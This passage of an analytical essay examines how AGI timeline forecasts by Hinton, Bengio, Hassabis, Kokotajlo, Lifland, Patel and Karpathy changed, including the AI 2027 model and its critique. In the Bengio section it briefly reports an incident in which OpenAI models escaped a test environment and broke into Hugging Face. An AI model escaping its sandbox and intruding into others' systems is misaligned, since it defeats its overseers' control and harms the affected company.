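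Since April 2025 Hinton has kept his ten-year limit, so its end date has moved later. Yet he told CNN in December 2025 that AI had "progressed even faster than I thought" (Landymore, *Godfather of AI Warns That It Will Replace Many More Jobs*). This time he did cite a rate, saying that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, which was METR's original figure. He predicted that AI was only years away from completing month-long software jobs. A month later METR published much shorter doubling times, but in November 2026 Hinton was still talking about ten years. The limit was probably too imprecise to reflect a change of a year or two, though he could also have accepted the faster trend without changing it, because software tasks are only part of human intelligence.

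Press accounts have often made Hinton sound more definite than he was. On 11 November he contrasted his own estimate of ten years with the view of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Hinton understood from Christiano's lectures that it might happen in the next 18 months, which he called "terrifying". A social media post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) said that Christiano had convinced him, but Hinton's own words don't go that far. Days later he gave a range of three to ten years on the American television program Firing Line, and the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) put only the three years in its headline.

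In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would be reading all medical scans within five years. He later told the BBC that he had been off by a factor of two or perhaps three. One miss is not enough evidence to correct his other dates. But in a remark quoted in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he also compared predicting exponential growth to looking into fog. He thinks one can see clearly for "maybe one or two years", and his entire three-to-ten-year window lies beyond that.

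### Bengio: one range with a confidence level

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043) for superhuman AI in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 essay on his website. By superhuman he meant an AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, though not necessarily all of them. He wrote that his range had been 20 to 100 years before ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten it.

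If the 5% outside his 95% interval splits evenly between the two ends, his median is roughly 2033 if his uncertainty is symmetrical in ratios (half as long or twice as long) and roughly 2035 if it is symmetrical in years. The same even split implies a 97.5% chance of superhuman AI by 2043. For comparison, Lifland's 90th percentile for an AI that only has to automate coding was 2085.

That seems more certain than Bengio's reasons justify. He argued that language models had improved unexpectedly fast just by getting bigger, so minor changes to the algorithms might close the rest of the gap in a few years. Billions of dollars were going into the attempt, and several groups were working on what the models lacked, especially deliberate reasoning. He also imagined a skeptic objecting that researchers often climb one mountain only to find another behind it. Bengio answered "Very true" and said that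 his concern didn't depend on scaling being enough. He accepted that superhuman AI might take many more decades. His arguments are good reasons not to rule out an early date, but they don't support leaving only a 2.5% chance for everything after 2043.

The size of his revision raises a similar doubt. He attached no confidence level to the old range, but if it was also a 95% interval, his odds that superhuman AI would arrive within 20 years went from 1:39 to 39:1. To justify that change, the new evidence had to be about 1,500 times more likely if superhuman AI arrives that soon than if it doesn't. Cotra's 2022 revision implied a factor of three. ChatGPT was a surprise, but hardly that large a one. The old range was probably a loose impression that he had never examined closely. He writes in the essay that he used to think superhuman AI was far off and there was no point in preparing for it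 yet.

His later statements concern other milestones. In October 2025, Fortune reported that he expected major risks from AI to start appearing in five to 10 years, which gives 2030–2035 (Fortune, 2025). An AI could become dangerous before or after it becomes superhuman, so this range can't be treated as a revision of his 2023 interval. Fortune printed almost the same sentence in May 2026. Counting from the second article would give 2031–2036, but the apparent delay comes from reused text.

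In February 2026 Bengio questioned whether it made sense to name a date for AGI. Current systems are "jagged", meaning they are excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* (Das, 2026) quotes him calling the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless", because an AI may be stupid in some ways while already dangerous in others.

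He has since become more worried about the near term. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview from November 2026, he gave no new number but said his sense of when things could go wrong had "certainly shifted towards earlier". He cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and an incident in July in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, has switched to research goals that could have an effect sooner, which is some evidence that he means it.

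### Hassabis: five to ten years, then two to three

Hassabis's estimate has moved the furthest in the shortest time. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, forecast in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that Hassabis told the podcast 20VC they were "pretty much on track", with a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. Yet in his interviews from 2025 and early 2026, his range began in 2030 or later.

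| Date | Where he said it | Estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | press briefing, reported by CNBC | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | Axios | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | around the India AI Impact Summit | 5 to 8 years | 2031–2034 |
| May 2026 | Stanford, after Google's developer conference | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
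| October 2026 | WSJ Magazine | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis used the same phrase in January 2026 as he had in March 2025, at the briefing described in StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind*, so his window for AGI moved ten months later. Between January and October 2026, the middle of the window moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029, more than four years earlier.

Accounts of the October interview disagree about what Hassabis had said before. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) says he shortened an estimate of three to five years, while Free Press Journal (2026) notes that other outlets give longer windows for earlier in the year and calls the trajectory disputed. Dating each figure resolves most of the conflict. The longer windows are from January and February. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) transcribes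 his May estimate as "2030 plus or minus a year", which was then between two and a half and five and a half years away, so the "three to five years" is probably the same estimate in other words. His October estimate puts AGI a little over a year earlier than the May one.

The definition might have shifted as well. At Davos, Hassabis described AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people, "and I mean all". He said it would have to invent a theory like general relativity, create a new genre of art as Picasso did, and match the physical skill of elite athletes. Today's systems, he said, were "nowhere near". He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train an AI on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In October he still asked for the full range of human cognition, but the accounts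 of that interview mention no physical skills. If he has dropped them, part of the change in his timeline comes from an easier definition of AGI.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of short timelines, agrees with the Davos definition and expects no AGI this decade. Hinton's views also cast doubt on the October date. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* that Hinton, asked about AI reaching Einstein's level, said "Maybe not in the next few years" and suggested the next 20. Hinton therefore sounds more cautious than Hassabis about the achievement Hassabis uses as his test, although Hinton is better known for alarm about AI.

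Hassabis's stated reasons explain only part of his revision. According to RTVI's *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет*, he guessed in December 2025 that AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) or AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go-playing program). In April 2026 he listed continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training), memory and dependable reasoning as unsolved, and on 20VC he also included long-term planning. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to agents that can carry out tasks with many steps. Better agents are evidence for a shorter timeline, but they don't show that anyone has made the breakthroughs he said were needed. He told the magazine "I'm updating nearer and nearer", which gives the direction of his revisions but not the cause.

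He also acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide, that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, so a listener can't tell how much of a range is forecast and how much is warning. Hinton has said something similar about his estimates of extinction risk, though not about his dates. He told the Guardian, "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*.

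### What a range without a probability leaves out

Ana, the invented forecaster whose median was 2032, could honestly give an interviewer several ranges. "2028 to 2030" covers 40% of her probability, "2028 to 2040" covers 75% and "2028 to 2060" covers 90%. Someone who heard only the first range would conclude that she was nearly sure AGI would arrive by 2030, although she thinks it is more likely to come later.

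Hassabis's latest window has the same ambiguity. It is one year wide, while his January window was five years wide. If both covered 80% of his probability, he became five times more precise in nine months while still waiting for breakthroughs. It seems more likely that "two to three years" is his single best guess and that he puts a good deal of probability after 2029. His median could then be 2030 or later, and his estimate could have changed less since May than the stated ranges suggest.

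A range given without a probability is also hard to score. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029, Hassabis's forecast will have been wrong, but the error would be serious if he had been 90% sure and unremarkable if he had been 40% sure. Hinton's 2023 statements are even harder to test because he allowed for anything from one year to 100.

Changes in wording also make Hinton's estimates hard to compare. In April 2025 he said there was "a good chance" within ten years, and in November 2026 that it "might happen within 10 years". Taken literally, this means he became less confident during a period when he said AI was beating his expectations. He was probably speaking loosely, but he gave no probabilities to check this against.

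Bengio used a better format in a 2023 essay, asking readers to put a probability on the statement that, without major changes in society or regulation, people will know within ten years how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford. If two forecasters answer 20% and 60%, readers can measure the disagreement, see how much either forecaster later changes their answer, and check in 2033 who was closer.

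## Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland: shortening to 2027, then lengthening in 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project publish median estimates and have compiled a dated record of them, whereas Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis mostly gave ranges without saying how probable they were. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post predicting the next five years of AI. He joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Lifland is a competitive forecaster who does much of the group's timelines modeling.

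In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed both men's median dates for AGI as far back as it could find them. The group now uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as its stand-in for AGI. In its model, such a system could automate 95% of US remote work if it appeared in today's world with a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare. Older entries in the list use looser milestones.

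### Kokotajlo's medians

| Date | Median | Milestone and basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Human-machine parity; the group's reading of his 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | The same question, now at 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" for AI |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI; he had joined OpenAI that year |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI that can do 99% of the jobs that are now fully remote |
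| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI; Lifland and a colleague's new argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | AGI; a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt after GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | AGI; progress somewhat slower than in AI 2027 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI; the group's new model |

The first two medians are guesses, each made years later from a single probability. The third is for a different event, roughly the point after which people can no longer steer how AI turns out, which could come before AGI. So the drop from 2050 to 2030 within one year is partly due to the change of event, and the group's list includes no reason for the rest. Still, Kokotajlo had made most of his move toward early dates by the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

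From December 2022 to January 2025, Kokotajlo kept naming 2027, while the expected wait shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. Naming a fixed year is a firmer commitment than repeating "five to ten years". Over the next twelve months, his median shifted later by about three and a half years, so in January 2026 he expected a longer wait than he had in 2022.

He attributed the first step, in February 2025, mainly to the argument behind the AI 2027 timelines model. He added that the "pretraining slowdown", the shrinking gains from training larger models on more text, probably made the argument convincing.

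### Lifland's medians

| Date | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI; he thought people drawn to AI safety leaned toward short timelines, and discounted their views |
| July 2022 | about 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4, and perhaps a fuller reading of Cotra's 2022 update |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | In part, time spent around people with shorter timelines |
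| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of his own model gave shorter dates than he expected, and AI did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the next model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The next model, with his adjustments |

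"Downlift" presumably refers to METR's finding that summer that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers. For two of the entries, Lifland wrote that he no longer remembered exactly why he had moved, an admission that is rare in this field. In his mid-2024 entry, he attributed the change partly to spending time with people who had short timelines, whose views he had discounted three years earlier. This confirms, for one forecaster, the kind of social influence that critics suspected in Cotra's case.

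His median fell five times in a row before it rose. This suggests he was adjusting too slowly, though five moves are too few to prove it.

In April 2025 he put a superhuman coder at 2030 and AGI one year later. By January 2026 he had the Automated Coder at mid-2032 and AGI two and a half years after that. About two of the three and a half years in this later rise come from later coding automation, and the rest from a longer gap between coding automation and AGI. The split is rough because an Automated Coder is easier to build than the superhuman coder it replaced, so the comparison understates the delay in coding and overstates the growth of the gap.

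### How the AI 2027 timelines model worked

In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the colleague whose argument had persuaded Kokotajlo, predicted when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company could run 30 copies of the AI per research engineer using 5% of its computing power, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

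One of their two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that the horizon was doubling every four and a half months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, with an 80% interval of one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic guessed six weeks. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. The method then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast, subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones, and shortened the whole path to account for AI's help with AI research.

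Under Lifland's guess, going from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes a little over 16 doublings. At a steady four and a half months each, they take 73 months and end in the spring of 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take 37 months and end in the spring of 2028. The small adjustments add about three months to either date. With every input at its median, the model's own dates were September 2028 on the steady path and January 2027 on the accelerating one, so the assumed help from AI took almost three years off the steady path and about a year and a half off the other. The early date therefore depended on that help and the 10% figure, and nobody had measured either.

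The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", first estimated when AI would match the best human scores on RE-Bench, using a fitted curve that gave a date in 2026. It then added the time needed to get from that benchmark to real work. Lifland's median for longer tasks was 18 months at the 2024 pace of progress. He added 3 months for large codebases, 6 for work without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for several projects at once, 1.7 for specialized skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had missed. The total was about three and a half years, which the method again shortened to account for AI's help.

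| Median year for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | not given |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall view | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The forecasting company FutureSearch put its own numbers into the same framework and got a date five years later than Jurkovic's. The framework organized the forecasters' judgments but did little to make them agree, and all three set their overall date later than the model's.

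### Why the scenario stayed in 2027

In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Lifland explained why *AI 2027* was set in that year. When the group began writing in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. By publication in April 2025 his median had moved to 2028, but the whole team still saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it, and moving the story by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gave the same two reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team saw about a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that fast.

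Both men's medians fell after 2027, Kokotajlo's by about one year and Lifland's by several, because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. *AI 2027* put the year in its title but explained only in a footnote that the story "depicts something like our mode" and that its authors' medians were somewhat later. A commenter quotes this footnote, the scenario's first, under the LessWrong post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*.

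Lifland also told Filan that the timelines model had not generated the story. The group worked on the model late, mainly to explain its own reasoning, and the 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's earlier judgment. Faults in the model therefore weaken the published support for 2027 but do not explain how the group arrived at that date.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long criticism of the model and its code. The AI Futures Project gave its full answer in December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

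titotal's main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10% less, then infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028 whether the AI starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond, and whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a month or a million years. A forecaster who chooses this curve has largely chosen the date already. titotal found the arguments for it thin, and showed that several other curves fit METR's past data about as well while giving dates from less than a year away to never.

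titotal also ran the model backward. For the years before 2025, it implied that AI had already sped up research far more than the 3 to 30% that Jurkovic himself estimated, and it matched METR's past measurements poorly. And although the write-up displayed a curve fitted to RE-Bench, the simulation did not use it. The forecasters had entered their own ranges for the date, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

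The group paid titotal $500 and conceded several of these points. The most important was a coding error in how AI's speedup of progress grows between today and the superhuman coder. In the group's own example, the speedup rises from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, and the code gave 3.06 at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this alone moved the model's median about nine months later. Combined with fixes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones of the group's own, it moved Lifland's time-horizon result from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

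The group also agreed that it had combined the pieces of the RE-Bench method badly, that one of its arguments for acceleration was wrong, and that it should have checked the model against past data. With the error fixed, the accelerating curve fit that data much better and the steady curve fit it worse. The group admitted this was luck, since it had not run the check before publishing.

The group did not change its position on the main question, whether growth in time horizons would accelerate, and now thought it should have given acceleration a probability above 45%. By METR's definition, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. The group also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

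Both arguments make it likely that the doublings get easier at some point. They are much weaker evidence on whether this had begun in 2025, when horizons were between minutes and hours. A forecast of 2027 depended on an early start, so the reply does not answer titotal's objection on this point.

The broader dispute was over whether to publish such models at all. titotal offered no rival forecast and advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The group answered that nobody can avoid acting on some guess about the date. They argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school is making a guess about AGI even without putting a number on it, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defense of building the model, but it doesn't make the model's output strong evidence. Lifland had never treated it as such, since his own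 median for a superhuman coder was already later than either method's.

### GPT-5 and Greenblatt's update

In an August 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt concluded from the trend in METR's time horizon alone that very short timelines had become less likely. By his figures, the horizon was doubling faster in 2025 than before, about every 135 days, but there had been no sudden jump.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon on METR's older tasks was a little over two hours, so reaching a working month would take a little over six doublings. If each doubling took 135 days, AI would reach that horizon around the end of 2027. At 210 days per doubling, the rate over the longer record, it would do so in early 2029. In the AI 2027 story, AI is close to automating all coding in early 2027. Even a one-month horizon by then would have required a doubling about every three months.

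The 135-day figure also almost exactly matched the four and a half months that the AI 2027 model used as its initial doubling time, so GPT-5 was not evidence against that assumption. The predicted acceleration had not appeared, but five months of data could hardly have shown it, because the model's second doubling was supposed to take only two weeks less than its first.

Kokotajlo talked with Greenblatt, agreed with the direction of his update and moved his own median to the end of 2029. Of the revisions in his list, this one is most clearly linked to a public measurement, which later changed. METR's January 2026 figure of 89 days roughly matched the three-month pace that the early-2027 date had required.

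### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project published its replacement model on 30 December 2025. It follows AI through three stages.

The model's first stage covers coding and ends with the Automated Coder. It now ties METR's 80% time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so changes in spending or in AI's help with research alter the trend.

The next stage is research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI that writes all the code still has to wait for experiments to run on the company's limited computing power. The model estimates how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated and how fast it improves from there. The stage ends when the AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning its taste matches that of the best human researcher.

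After that, AI improves AI, and the outcome depends on whether each doubling of its boost to research takes more or less time than the one before. Better taste shortens the next doubling, but good ideas also become harder to find, which lengthens it. In the old model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last, so if the first took a year, any number of doublings would fit within three and a half years. In the new model's median case, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so starting from the same one-year doubling, the first four would take more than five years. The simulations also include growing computing power, which shortens the doublings. Each doubling is faster than the last in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the old model.

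Lifland thinks this last part is too slow, because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds better chips or automates the wider economy. He expects the Automated Coder a year and a half later than the model does, but AGI a year and a half earlier.

### How much of the delay was new evidence

To compare the two models, the group kept the milestone fixed at the old superhuman coder and used Lifland's inputs, each set to its median. The old model gave January 2027 if the horizon accelerates and September 2028 if it doesn't. The new model gave December 2031, which is three to five years later, as published. The group broke the five-year difference down as follows.

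| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |

At least three of the five years come from corrections to the model. The old model left out the computing power that experiments use. It also assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, when each improvement makes the next one harder to find. And it still contained an error that titotal had found. Fixing that error accounts for about half of another correction in the same row, to the estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding.

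Only 0.6 years clearly come from a new measurement, the slower-than-expected growth of the 80% horizon. The group pointed out that this measurement leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% horizon. The other 1.4 years mix new information with new judgment. Counting all 2 years as evidence would bring the share to 40%, while counting only the measurement gives 12%.

The modeling mistakes in the breakdown all made the forecast dates earlier, which raises the question of how hard anyone had looked for mistakes while the results matched what Kokotajlo already believed.

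The new model didn't settle the dispute over acceleration either. With Kokotajlo's inputs, assuming that the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate delays the model's date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubles about every four months, as it seemed to be doing in late 2025, the date is 2030.

Kokotajlo's own intuition was that events would unfold much as in AI 2027, "just maybe taking a year or two longer", but he mostly followed the model instead. He widened the range on both sides, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. He thought it more likely than not that benchmark progress would slow in the next year or two, because companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the same pace. METR's November 2026 figure of 3.6 months per doubling shows no such slowdown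 so far.

He also wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines and that he expected to shorten his estimate when he revisited it in one to three months, but he left his median unchanged. If he expected to shorten it, he should have done so that day, unless he thought a small move earlier was likely and a large move later was possible but unlikely. He did not give that reason, and he did shorten his timelines in 2026.

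### The postponement in the press

Gary Marcus, who had criticized AI 2027 when it came out, treated Kokotajlo's November 2025 statement as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

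Marcus was right on the narrow point, but barely. Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and a median in the middle of 2030 means a little under even odds by the end of 2029. Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that no sound analysis had ever supported the idea. Kokotajlo's forecast did not support that certainty, since it still left a substantial chance of AGI before then. Marcus's criticism of the analysis was better supported, as titotal's findings show, but errors in an argument for 2027 do not show that 2027 was impossible.

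In January 2026, after the new model appeared, several newspapers reported the change as a delay from 2027 to 2034. The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc had implied that the group was once confident of 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror had compared the old modal year with the new model's result using median inputs. The same four papers had also presented the default date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although a note on the page explained that it used Lifland's inputs. The group accepted part of the blame because it had never prominently displayed its old medians or its new modes, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

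Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, which accounts for about two and a half years of the apparent seven-year delay. Another year is the gap between his old mode and his old median. The remaining three or so years must come from Lifland's inputs or from a later milestone than AGI. Lifland's median moved further than Kokotajlo's, by three and a half years, but it had never been 2027.

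## Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy: continual learning and reliability as reasons for later dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines in 2025 mostly because they found mistakes in a model. That same year, two others argued for later dates based on their own attempts to put AI to work. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and company heads on his podcast, argued that AI lacks continual learning, so it does not improve on the job as an employee does. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, agreed and added that making AI reliable takes far longer than making it impressive.

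### Patel's argument

Patel (2025) wrote in a June essay that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at this work. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and learning what he and his audience liked. A model could do something similar within a session, improving its suggestions after he rewrote a bad paragraph, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

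Patel concluded that these models could do many office tasks but not hold office jobs. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stopped, because they could collect training data for each kind of task. Patel thought that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

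He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models, so he expected it to take years. He gave two dates on which he would accept an even bet:

| Date | What AI can do by then |
|---|---|
| 2028 | A small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week |
| 2032 | Learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work |

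Bricken and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected the tax-filing agent by the end of 2026. Patel doubted it because an AI may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which slows training. There is also no large dataset of recorded computer use to train on. He added that ideas that look simple in hindsight can take years to develop, citing the two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

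Patel's 2032 date was close to a forecast of superintelligence. Copies of a model that learned on the job could pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect learn every job in the economy at once. He also thought the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply after 2030, because developers could not keep quadrupling training computation every year. Cotra had defended the bend in her 2022 distribution with the same argument.

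The last step of this argument is weak because an AI that can't learn on the job might still help researchers find out how to build one that can. An AI 2027 author, probably Kokotajlo, made this point in a reply to the essay. He gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to automate coding first and then speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt also expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job. He doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most tasks, since AI agents still did worse at software engineering than people who had only three hours, which left little time to learn on the job. Yet his median for things "going crazy" was also about 2032, though he didn't share Patel's main reason for that date.

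### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Karpathy responded to talk of "the year of agents" by telling Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "the decade of agents" would be more accurate. By an agent he meant something a company would hire in place of an employee or intern. He said existing agents were not intelligent enough, handled images and computers poorly, and forgot what people told them. He thought fixing all of this would take about ten years, which the episode's title presents as a date for AGI.

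When Patel asked Karpathy why he had not said one year or fifty, Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching predictions turn out wrong and said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." His ten-year estimate is therefore an intuition, and his arguments explain only why he thought the wait would be longer than a year or two.

When Karpathy wrote nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a small chatbot, he found autocomplete useful but coding agents "not net useful." He had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step, and the models kept trying to restore the standard one. He concluded that AI was poor at writing code unlike anything written before, which AI research requires, and this was one reason he doubted that AI would soon automate the field.

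Karpathy's other argument came from self-driving cars. Around 2014 he rode through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. Eleven years later he still considered it unfinished. He described the work as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about as much work as the last. In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three nines. He thought serious software needs similar reliability, because one mistake could leak millions of people's Social Security numbers.

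Patel objected that much of the effort on self-driving had gone into teaching cars to understand what they saw, while language models already come with general understanding. Companies can also copy a model for far less than it costs to build a car. Karpathy accepted that software spreads much faster than anything physical, but he wasn't sure how much of that understanding models have without further work.

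### What each extra nine is worth

Suppose an AI must get all 50 steps of a task right, and each step has the same independent chance of success. At 99% per step, the AI has about a 61% chance of finishing the task (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 95% (0.999^50). The same formula gives the longest task the AI can finish at a chosen success rate.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
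|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Each extra nine of reliability lets the AI finish tasks about ten times as long, which is 3.3 doublings of task length. If every nine takes the same amount of time, task length grows exponentially, as it does on METR's chart. So Karpathy's march of nines is compatible with METR's trend, and the disagreement is about how long a nine takes. Two or three nines in five years means 20 to 30 months each, or a doubling every six to nine months. METR's original estimate of seven months falls in that range. At the November 2026 rate of 3.6 months, a nine takes only a year.

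Real agents can do better or worse than this model predicts. An agent that catches nine out of ten of its own mistakes raises its per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% without getting better at the steps themselves. But GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which looks more like a missing skill than bad luck.

METR's published horizons depend heavily on the required success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, although the two figures come from different versions of METR's task set. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours. For both models, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it trails by two doublings, or about seven months at the November rate.

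Karpathy wanted reliability much higher than 80%. If METR's curve held at higher success rates, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about ten minutes at 99%. Raising that to 16 hours would take 6.6 doublings, which is two years at the November rate and almost four at the original one. The calculation extrapolates well beyond METR's measurements, and the last nines of reliability could be harder to gain than the early ones. Still, it suggests that a demand for reliability justifies a delay of a few years, and that Karpathy needed his other objections to justify ten.

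### Whether anything can stand in for continual learning

One substitute for continual learning is a longer context window, the text a model can process at once. Karpathy compared this to working memory, and what a model learned in training to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. When the window fills up, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces the session with a summary. Patel found that the agent would then sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expected summaries to fail more often outside software, where less of the relevant knowledge is written down.

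Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He placed learning within the context window somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026). Mowshowitz also asked what would happen to anything a model learned on the job if its developer replaced it every two months. Each replacement would wipe out that knowledge, but it would also give users a better model.

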